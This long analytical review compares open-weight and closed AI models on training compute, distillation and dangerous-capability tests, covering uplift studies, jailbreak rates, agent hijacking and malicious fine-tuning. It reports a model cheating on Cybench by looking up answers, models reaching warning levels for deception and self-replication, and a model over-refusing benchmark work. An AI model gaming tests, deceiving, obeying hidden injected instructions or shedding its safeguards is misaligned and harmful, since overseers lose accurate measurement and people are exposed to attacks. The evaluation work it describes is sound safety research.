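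Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token. Its compute estimate implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens, almost the same as Kimi K2, so nearly all of the thirteenfold difference in compute between the two models comes from active parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro is about as sparse as Kimi K2, with 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters active, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. But closed developers can also use mixtures of experts, and outside analysts usually assume they do. The mixture-of-experts design explains how open-weight models overtook GPT-4 with less compute, but it explains little about their gap with GPT-5.

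### Training on stronger models' outputs

Distillation helps followers more than leaders. The term strictly means training a small model to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next token, but in current debates it usually means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The follower pays for the answers, but its FLOP count excludes the compute used to produce the stronger model.

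Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with it. At the roughly 10,000 tokens per exchange suggested by Nathan Lambert, that comes to 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the data Kimi K2 trained on. But distillation can work with much less. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples from R1, or about 4 billion tokens, and they reached scores on the MATH benchmark that would otherwise have taken orders of magnitude more pretraining compute.

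On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, the saving was only severalfold. The distilled models also got worse as they got smaller:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

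The 7-billion-parameter model kept most of R1's performance in mathematics but lost much of it in science. Anyone judging distillation by mathematics scores would greatly overestimate how much broad knowledge it transfers.

People disagree about how much of the open-weight models' progress comes from distillation. Those who think it matters a lot can cite the scale of the alleged collection, the small amount of data needed, and stylistic evidence. For example, analysts who compared the words that different models overuse concluded that DeepSeek may have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Google's. This stylistic evidence is weak, though, and Epoch AI mentions similar suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek.

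Lambert thinks 100 billion tokens from Claude could "meaningfully improve" a model's later training, but argues that strong reasoning usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. A developer that only copied answers would miss that step. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could just copy finished models.

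Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes followers several times more efficient, but not ten times. Some of its better evidence comes from Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of the method, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving in that case.

If distillation made Kimi K2.5 four times as efficient and half a year of better methods added a factor of 1.5, together they would account for a factor of six in the 11-fold gap. The remaining factor of about two is small enough to come from an error in the estimate of GPT-5's training compute.

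### Overestimates of closed models' compute

Closed developers rarely publish parameter or token counts, so Epoch AI estimated the compute of many of their models from benchmark scores. It fitted a curve to models whose compute is known and read off the amount that matches a given score. When Epoch tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. DeepSeek-V2 used 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴.

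The DeepSeek-V2 error suggests how outsiders could overestimate the training compute of the best closed models. The method infers compute from scores, so its estimate is too high when an unusually efficient developer gets high scores from little compute. Epoch AI did not use this method for reasoning models, for which the relationship between compute and scores may differ. It based its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on looser reasoning about the model's size and its predecessors.

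On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and that many had used considerably less. These figures include reinforcement learning, and the models include some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

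Outside analysts quickly lowered their estimates. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that the Opus 4 models began with a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After the disclosure, he considered about a quarter of that figure. But he noted that "most" allows exceptions, and guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

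The disclosure reduces the estimated compute gap but does not eliminate it. A Claude model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP would have used about 17 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, and perhaps five to ten times as much as Kimi K3. Closed developers also have much more compute for experiments, which these figures exclude.

### Compute as a measure of danger

Epoch AI notes in a study of compute thresholds that the European Union's AI Act uses one of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B are above it. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 are below it, although each scores at least 14 points higher than GPT-4. If danger rises with general capability, the threshold includes GPT-4 but misses four more dangerous models.

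A higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP misses even more models. Anthropic called it a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53. McCandlish now says that this threshold alone would miss some highly capable models, and that relying on it left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has instead recommended 10²⁵, which would cover more of its own models. Kimi K3 would exceed that threshold if it was trained on more than 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than Kimi K2 was.

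No fixed training compute threshold for regulating models will work for long. Epoch AI found that as training runs grow, regulators must either cover a large number of models or raise the threshold. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so regulators would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models at a fixed level of danger.

Training compute still gives some indication of who can build a frontier model from scratch. The LessWrong user backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements to monitor large computing clusters, because dangerous models might soon need too little compute for the monitoring to detect. Nesov replied that this depends on the point at which dangerous abilities appear. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take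 10²⁶ FLOP.

People who download an open-weight model don't need the compute that was used to train it, and any fine-tuning they do to add skills would barely change the total FLOP count. The count also doesn't measure what a model learned. Moonshot says it removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. If it replaced that material with the same number of tokens on other subjects, the training compute would be the same as if it had kept the material, and only a test of hacking skills could detect the difference.

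## Tests of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1

Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 make up most of the early safety record, and their developers tested them in very different ways. Meta tested whether Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, helped people break into computers or plan chemical and biological attacks. DeepSeek measured how often R1 gave unsafe answers, which shows little about what an attacker could achieve with it. Alibaba published a filter that others can run alongside Qwen.

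### Meta's hacking experiment

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, which means attacking systems to find their weaknesses. The other half, whom the researchers called novices, had technical backgrounds but no such expertise.

Each volunteer spent an hour on a challenge from Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service, with internet access but no language model. They then spent an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty, this time with Llama 3.1 405B available as a chatbot. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed: exploring the network, finding a vulnerability, exploiting it, and gaining higher privileges on the machine.

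With Llama, novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes per phase. Neither change in completed phases was statistically significant. No novice finished a whole challenge, with or without Llama.

A result like this can rule out a very large uplift but not a moderate one. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they could detect only large effects, because success rates varied so much between people. Suppose that novices complete one phase on average without the model, and that the change between the two challenges has a standard deviation of one phase. With 31 novices, the standard error of the average change is 1/√31, or 0.18 phases. The experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, at the usual 5% significance level, only if the true improvement were at least about 2.8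 standard errors. That is half a phase, or 50% more than novices complete without the model.

Under those assumptions, the experiment would usually miss an uplift smaller than about 35%. If Llama did help novices complete 22% more phases, the result would be significant only about one time in four. The 95% confidence interval around the observed 22% would run from about 15% fewer phases to 59% more. That rules out a doubling of what novices can do in an hour, but not an uplift that a criminal would find useful.

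All the volunteers worked without Llama first, so practice could have made the model look more helpful than it was. If half had started with Llama, the researchers could have separated its effect from that of practice. Other problems could have hidden a benefit from using it. Some second sessions may have run into scheduled meetings, and some volunteers hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted to give the observers complete output.

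### Llama as an autonomous attacker

Meta also let Llama attack a computer by itself. The model wrote Linux commands, ran them on one virtual machine, read the output and wrote more commands to try to break into a second machine with known vulnerabilities. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on the release, the 70-billion-parameter model had 20 attempts and the 405-billion-parameter model had 23. Both were good at finding open ports and network services, but every attempt to run an exploit failed and neither model gained access.

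This is a lower bound on what the models could do. Wan and colleagues did not try fine-tuning, a more elaborate harness, or prompts that make a model reason step by step, and they warned that a skilled user who put work into these methods might get better results. Anyone has been able to download the weights and try them since July 2024.

In Meta's other cyber tests, Llama 3.1 405B performed close to GPT-4 Turbo, a closed model. Llama did about 22% better than GPT-4 Turbo at exploiting flaws in very small programs written for the test. In simulated phishing, where a model tries to talk a target into compromising their own security, four people rated each model's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Llama 2.62 and the open-weight Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. The targets were also language models, so the ratings are weak evidence of how many real people the attacks would fool.

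### Meta's chemical and biological planning study

In its weapons test, Meta gave two-person teams six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal scientific training, and others had some training and practical experience. The plans had to cover acquiring an agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it. Control teams used only the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3 models with web search, tools for running code, and a preloaded library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers.

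Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then graded the plans for scientific accuracy, detail, chance of avoiding detection and chance of success. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports no significant uplift, either overall or for any model size or type of weapon. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of increasing the danger from such attacks.

The tools make this a stronger test than one in which people chat with a bare model. But Meta did not say how many teams took part. It had run a preliminary study and a power analysis, which calculates the sample needed to detect an effect of a given size, and it judged its sample sufficient. It did not say what size of effect it had in mind, and "no significant uplift" means very different things at different sample sizes. The standard formula for comparing two equal groups gives these figures:

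| Teams per condition | Smallest uplift detected 80% of the time | Where the average team with Llama would rank among control teams |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 standard deviations | 90th percentile |
| 30 | 0.7 standard deviations | 77th percentile |
| 100 | 0.4 standard deviations | 66th percentile |

With ten teams per condition, Meta could easily have missed an effect large enough to lift an average team above three-quarters of the other teams. The comparisons by model and by weapon type each used fewer teams, so they could have missed even larger effects.

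The study also measured only planning, not laboratory work, so it could not show whether Llama would help someone whose cultures kept dying. A real group could spend months on its plan, which might make the model more useful or give the group time to find the same material without the model.

Meta's experiments are still better evidence of low danger than the absence of attacks, because people tried to do the harmful tasks and specialists checked how far they got. Their results apply to a model about as capable as the first GPT-4.

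### Meta's rules for release

In February 2025, Meta (2025) published a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. It starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the automated break-in of a well-protected company network, and asks how far a model would help someone bring them about. There are three risk levels:

| Level | Test | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Stops development if it can't reduce the risk |
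| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable a whole scenario | Does not release the model |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Releases the model |

Meta did not set a numerical threshold for "significant uplift" because it thought the science of evaluation was not yet good enough. Senior managers make the final judgement after hearing from experts.

The Center for AI Policy objected that "uniquely" is unclear. If another model could already enable the same attack, Meta might decide that its own model did not uniquely enable it. This is a serious gap for open-weight models, which usually reach a capability after closed models do and lack their safeguards. The rule against releasing high-risk models partly closes the gap, since it blocks release of a model that provides significant uplift, whether or not that uplift is unique. But the framework covers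 only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a model that trailed the frontier might not be covered.

Meta released the first Llama 4 models two months later. In the model card, Meta described specialist tests for chemical and biological weapons and tests of automated hacking, and concluded that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyber attacks. Meta gave no scores or sample sizes, so outsiders can check much less than they can for Llama 3.1.

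The framework's second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, replaces "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute", which removes much of the ambiguity. It adds loss of control as a third area of catastrophic risk, alongside cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta now promises to report on the risks of every frontier release, and to update the report if a model moves from closed to open release. It says its assessments typically use a version of the model without safety measures.

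Meta also commits less firmly to openness in the second version. In the transparency section of the first, Meta said it intended to continue releasing models openly. In the same section of the second, it lists weights among the things it may share and treats closed and open release as alternatives. By then, the leading open-weight models came from other developers. The three highest-scoring ones in Epoch AI's September 2026 data were all Chinese.

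### What Alibaba published for Qwen

Alibaba's May 2025 technical report on Qwen3 gives scores for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and languages. It includes no tests of the model's capabilities in biological weapons, cyber attack or autonomous action.

The company's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter that classifies users' requests and models' answers by how safe they are. The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 80.8 on tests with Chinese requests, while PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a filter more than ten times its size, averaged 68.4. A company that runs a chatbot on Qwen can use the filter to block harmful requests, but someone who downloads Qwen to misuse it will leave the filter out.

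Much of the other evidence on Qwen comes from competitors' tests that included it for comparison. In Meta's phishing test, an automated judge found Qwen 2 72B significantly more successful than Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek included Qwen2.5 72B in its refusal tests. These comparisons provide some evidence about particular Qwen models, but they are a poor substitute for a study designed to find the limits of a model's capabilities.

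### DeepSeek's safety report on R1

DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025 with a paper on how it trained the model. A revised, peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* that September. By then, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The revised paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), includes a long safety report. Some of the report's comparison scores date from April 2025, three months after R1's release.

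The safety report covers bias, refusals, performance in 50 languages, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. For the central test, the researchers wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 topics, including terrorism, drugs, cybercrime and family ethics. English translations brought the total to 1,120 questions. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was safe, unsafe or a refusal. The researchers then combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak prompts and repeated the test.

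| Model | Unsafe answers, direct questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |

The filter in the last row runs on DeepSeek's service. It looks for certain keywords in a user's question and sends suspicious conversations to DeepSeek-V3, which checks them against eleven rules. DeepSeek published the instructions it gives V3 and advised anyone offering R1 to the public to build something similar. But the filter is not part of the weights, so anyone who downloads R1 gets the unfiltered version that gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time.

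Without its filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of questions about illegal behaviour, the highest rate of any model in the comparison. With the filter, the rate was 6.6%. Guo and colleagues write that R1 performs exceptionally well on these questions, which is a fair description only of the filtered service.

These tests don't measure whether the unsafe answers would work. A judge can mark an answer about explosives as unsafe even if the instructions are wrong. Some of the failures had nothing to do with physical danger. On HarmBench, a public test of harmful requests, unfiltered R1 scored 35 out of 100, a poor result that the researchers attribute to questions about intellectual property, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World".

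The researchers say that R1's better reasoning could make dangerous plans more practical, and that further training could remove its protections. The first claim is about dangerous capability, and an uplift study could have tested it. The safety report contains no such study and no tests of biology, hacking or autonomy.

### Chinese institutes and a later framework

Some Chinese research institutes have tested dangerous capabilities themselves. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed recent models in seven areas: cyber attack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, autonomous AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. Its report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks a risk the laboratory considers intolerable.

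No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber attack or autonomous AI research. Some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for self-replication or deception. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and said it would need more detailed work to reach a firmer conclusion.

The February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added harder cyber scenarios and examined how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. It covers five areas but not biology and chemistry, where the laboratory had been least certain. In the same month, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) published *ForesightSafety Bench*, another set of frontier-risk tests, led by the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

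These institutes partly fill the gap that Alibaba and DeepSeek left, but by the time they test an open-weight model, nobody can recall it.

China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic cyber or biological misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford, cited in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This has given developers more reason to test for politically sensitive output than for dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek's filter fits that description, since its eleven rules forbid not only help with weapons and hacking but also swearing, predictions of stock market crashes and advice on getting around network restrictions.

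The Chinese developer Z.ai has since gone further. It published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 when it released the model in June 2026. In November, three of its staff and five people from Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which covers open-weight models in general. The framework came almost two years after the release of R1. It is a plan for managing risk, so its value depends on the tests that Z.ai runs under it.

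### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published the first comprehensive comparison by a government agency of DeepSeek's models with American ones on 30 September 2025, as reported in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). It tested R1, the May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1, which DeepSeek released in August, running all three from their downloaded weights. It compared them on 19 benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

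CAISI later published many of the scores side by side. Cybench has 40 hacking challenges, and CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit publicly known software flaws.

| Benchmark | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | gpt-oss | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cyber) | 16.7% | 35.5% | 40.0% | 49.5% | 46.9% | 73.5% |
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 26.7% | 36.0% | 36.7% | 42.2% | 66.7% | 65.6% |
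| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 25.4% | 44.6% | 54.8% | 42.6% | 66.7% | 63.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 72.6% | 81.3% | 79.3% | 71.2% | 78.8% | 86.9% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3% | 73.3% | 77.6% | 72.9% | 66.7% | 91.9% |

CAISI said in its summary that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1. That fits the software result, where Opus 4 solved 22% more, but on each of the two cyber benchmarks the best American model solved over 80% more.

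R1-0528 and Opus 4 came out in the same month, so neither had the advantage of being newer. R1-0528 did slightly better in science and clearly better in mathematics, but it solved only 36% of the CVE-Bench tasks, while Opus 4 solved 67%. Someone who judged R1-0528 by its reputation for reasoning would have overestimated its hacking ability.

DeepSeek-R1, which had been downloaded millions of times, solved a sixth of the Cybench challenges. V3.1, released seven months later, solved more than twice as many. Any absence of AI-assisted attacks in the spring of 2025 is therefore evidence about a model much weaker at hacking than the one people could download by the autumn.

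These scores call for some caution because CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench task by looking up the answer online, and none for R1 or R1-0528. This cheating can't explain much of the difference in scores. If GPT-5 had cheated in every attempt at three of the 40 tasks, its score without them would still be about 66%.

The second problem, which concerns R1, is more serious. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 49.2% of SWE-Bench Verified, nearly twice the 25.4% that CAISI measured, although their GPQA scores were close. GPQA's science questions need only an answer, while performance on software and hacking tasks depends on the harness. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that R1 could not use tools such as search engines, so a general-purpose agent harness probably suited it badly. With a harness built around its weaknesses, R1 might have solved more than a sixth of the hacking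 challenges.

The evaluation also served a political purpose. The Trump administration had asked for it in its AI Action Plan, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used it to declare that "American AI dominates". Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, hoped it would help pass a bill banning DeepSeek from government devices. This political interest is a reason to check the results, which anyone can do for DeepSeek's models because their weights are public.

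### Compliance and capability

The CAISI finding that attracted most attention was that R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8% for the American reference models. DeepSeek's own test of R1 had a similar result, with 85.9% of answers unsafe under jailbreaks. DeepSeek had an incentive to report a lower rate, so the weakness is real regardless of any political motives behind CAISI's report.

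A model's compliance with harmful requests measures its safeguards rather than its capability, because it can try to carry out a request and fail. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that DeepSeek's models gave detailed answers about phishing and malware in at least 95% of tests. The same models did much worse than GPT-5 at the hacking challenges.

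A rough calculation shows how compliance and capability combine. Suppose an open-weight model obeys 94% of an attacker's requests and can succeed at 36% of the tasks. The attacker succeeds about 34% of the time, and removing the remaining refusals would raise that only to 36%. With a closed model that obeys 8% of requests and can succeed at 74% of the tasks, the attacker succeeds about 6% of the time, but that would rise to 74% if someone stole the model's weights and removed its refusals. CAISI measured compliance and hacking on different tasks, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it shows why capability matters more once a model is public.

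Strong safeguards can also make capability harder to measure. When the non-profit SaferAI tested models in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that the testers could not finish the cyber benchmark, The Next Web reported. A low score on such a test may reflect refusals rather than a lack of capability.

CAISI tested a different risk, agent hijacking, in which malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads divert it from the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on the American frontier models, and in the simulation they sent phishing emails and ran malware. This vulnerability puts users of DeepSeek's models at risk, but it does not make the models more useful to a skilled attacker.

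Because R1's safeguards are weak, its safety record is better evidence about its capability than a well-protected model's would be. If a model has strong refusals, an absence of attacks might mean only that the refusals worked. Ordinary jailbreaks got past R1's refusals, so the absence of attacks using R1 is more likely due to low capability or a lack of people trying than to the refusals.

### Tests by model

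| Model | Who tested it | Domains | Before or after release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Help for human hackers | Published at release, July 2024 | No significant uplift among 62 volunteers |
| Llama 3.1 70B and 405B | Meta | Autonomous cyber attack | Published at release | All attempts to run exploits failed |
| Llama 3.1 70B and 405B | Meta | Planning chemical and biological attacks | Published at release | No significant uplift; number of teams not stated |
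| Llama 4 | Meta | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber attack | Published at release, April 2025 | No catastrophic cyber risk found; no scores given |
| Qwen 2 72B | Meta | Phishing | After | More successful than Llama 3.1 405B |
| Qwen2.5 72B | DeepSeek | Refusals and jailbreaks | After | 13.8% unsafe answers, 29.7% with jailbreaks |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Refusals, bias and jailbreaks | After, published September 2025 | 25.2% unsafe answers, 85.9% with jailbreaks |
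| Recent frontier models | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Seven risk areas | After, July 2025 | No red lines crossed; biology and chemistry uncertain |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | CAISI | Cyber, software, science and mathematics | After, September 2025 | 17%, 36% and 40% on Cybench; GPT-5 scored 74% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | CAISI | Jailbreaks | After, September 2025 | Complied with 94% of malicious requests; US models with 8% |

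## Biology and chemistry: how open and closed models compare

Meta's planning study compared people who had Llama 3.1 with people who had only the internet, so it could not measure how far Llama trailed closed models in biology. Measuring that requires giving open-weight and closed models the same test. Few comparisons of this kind have been published, and the most complete set of biology scores for the open-weight models of 2026 includes no closed models.

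### What each kind of test can show

Knowledge questions are the easiest kind of test to run, but two models that score the same on them can still differ a good deal in practical skill. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a small programming model, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b both scored 86% on it. On BioLP-Bench, where a model has to find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail, gpt-oss-120b scored 25% and Llama 4 Maverick scored 16%.

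UK AISI wrote harder, open-ended questions and kept them private. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biologists in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best model's score was about 60% higher than theirs.

In a troubleshooting test, the model reads about a failed experiment and has to work out what went wrong. People learn much of the knowledge this requires at the bench and rarely write it down. By late 2025, every frontier model that UK AISI tested was better at troubleshooting than the institute's human experts. Some had also begun to beat the experts on questions about photographs, for example of bacterial colonies in a dish.

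In a protocol-writing test, the model writes full instructions for an experiment. UK AISI grades these on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means an essential component is missing. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and laboratory work later confirmed that some were feasible in practice.

Uplift trials compare how well people perform with and without a model, so unlike these tests, they account for human errors such as misreading the instructions or contaminating a sample. That makes them the most direct evidence about misuse. They are also expensive, and slow enough that better models may have replaced the ones in the trial by the time the results come out.

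### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a troubleshooting test from the non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which concern laboratory methods and leave out explicitly hazardous material. Most of the 279 questions need images, so testers often give open-weight models only the hundred or so text-only questions.

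Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. A random guess succeeds about one time in 15 with four statements and less than one time in 1,000 with ten.

This strict scoring turns moderate differences in reliability into large differences in score. Suppose a question has seven statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 80% of the time. The virologist then gets the whole question right 21% of the time (0.8⁷), which is about what experts score on the test. A model that judges each statement correctly 92% of the time gets the whole question right 56% of the time (0.92⁷), which is about the best open-weight score.

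The DeepSeek-R1 score below comes from a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) carries the report in Chinese translation. The scores for the other 2025 models come from Meta's tests. The 2026 scores come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares the American company's first open-weight model, Beam, with 12 others.

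| Model | Weights published | VCT, text-only | Human experts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 38.6% | 22.6% | CNAS |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 27.3% | 22% | Meta |
| Qwen3-Coder | July 2025 | 25.7% | 22% | Meta |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 40.7% | 22% | Meta |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 50.5% | 21.1% | Reflection AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 52% | 21.1% | Reflection AI |
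| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 56.4% | 21.1% | Reflection AI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 50.5% | 21.1% | Reflection AI |
| Beam | November 2026 | 52% | 21.1% | Reflection AI |

Meta used 101 questions and Reflection AI used 107 from a July 2026 version of the test, but the experts' scores suggest that the two sets are about equally hard. With 107 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of roughly nine points, so the order of the 2026 models means little. The rise since 2025 is more convincing, because none of the four earlier models reached 41% and all five later ones passed 50%.

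Results on other SecureBio tests are similar. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work with viruses that worry biosecurity specialists. Experts scored 31% on questions matched to their fields. gpt-oss scored 48% in Meta's assessment, and Beam, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max scored 60% or 61% in Reflection AI's.

The open-weight models of 2026 thus score well above human experts on written virology questions. It is harder to establish how far they trail the best closed models. The best direct comparison, from OpenAI, is more than a year old.

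### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

Developers had usually reported how often the released version of a model refused harmful requests, but those figures no longer apply once someone fine-tunes it. OpenAI therefore tried to find out in advance how dangerous a determined attacker could make gpt-oss.

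The researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own best reinforcement learning methods.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. For the biology version, they also trained the model to answer biology questions using a web browser and gave it extra practice at finding errors in laboratory protocols, its weakest skill. They gave another copy similar training in hacking.

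OpenAI then compared the result with an absolute standard and a relative one. The absolute standard was the "High" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help that enables them to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so a weaker model should be too. The relative standard was three models that people could already download, DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

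| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| Long answers on stages of threat creation | Lower | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly above all three |
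| Four SecureBio tests, including the VCT | About level on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a browser |

Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were released too late for the SecureBio tests. The fine-tuned model still did worse than human experts on the protocol errors after the extra training.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cyber, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues found that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not advance them much. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

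Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser, neither of which requires a budget in the millions. An ordinary attacker with modest resources could therefore get much of the same improvement as the expert OpenAI imagined.

### Limits of the gpt-oss study

OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, gpt-oss, so the study underestimates the worst that people could do with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. Gpt-oss also had a browser in tests where the others did not. When the researchers tested gpt-oss without browsing or fine-tuning, at least one other open-weight model did about as well on most tests, which supports the claim that gpt-oss added little to what was already available.

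The estimate for gpt-oss may be too low. The researchers used a fairly small set of training data that covered only some of the relevant skills, and the software around the model was simple. They did not try to restore the hazardous biology that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. They did try having the model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer, but this did not help.

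Most of the tests were also harmless substitutes for the real task. OpenAI judged whether the fine-tuned model reached the threshold by comparing its scores with o3's, and did not run a trial to see whether novices got further with it. A model could score below o3 on these tests and still help a novice more, for example because it is easier to use or makes fewer things up.

The researchers themselves raise a more serious problem with relative standards. If each developer shows only that its model is slightly better than the last one, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level without any release looking like a large step. They recommend considering absolute risk as well and warn that even small open-weight models may reach High if progress continues.

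### What later developers did

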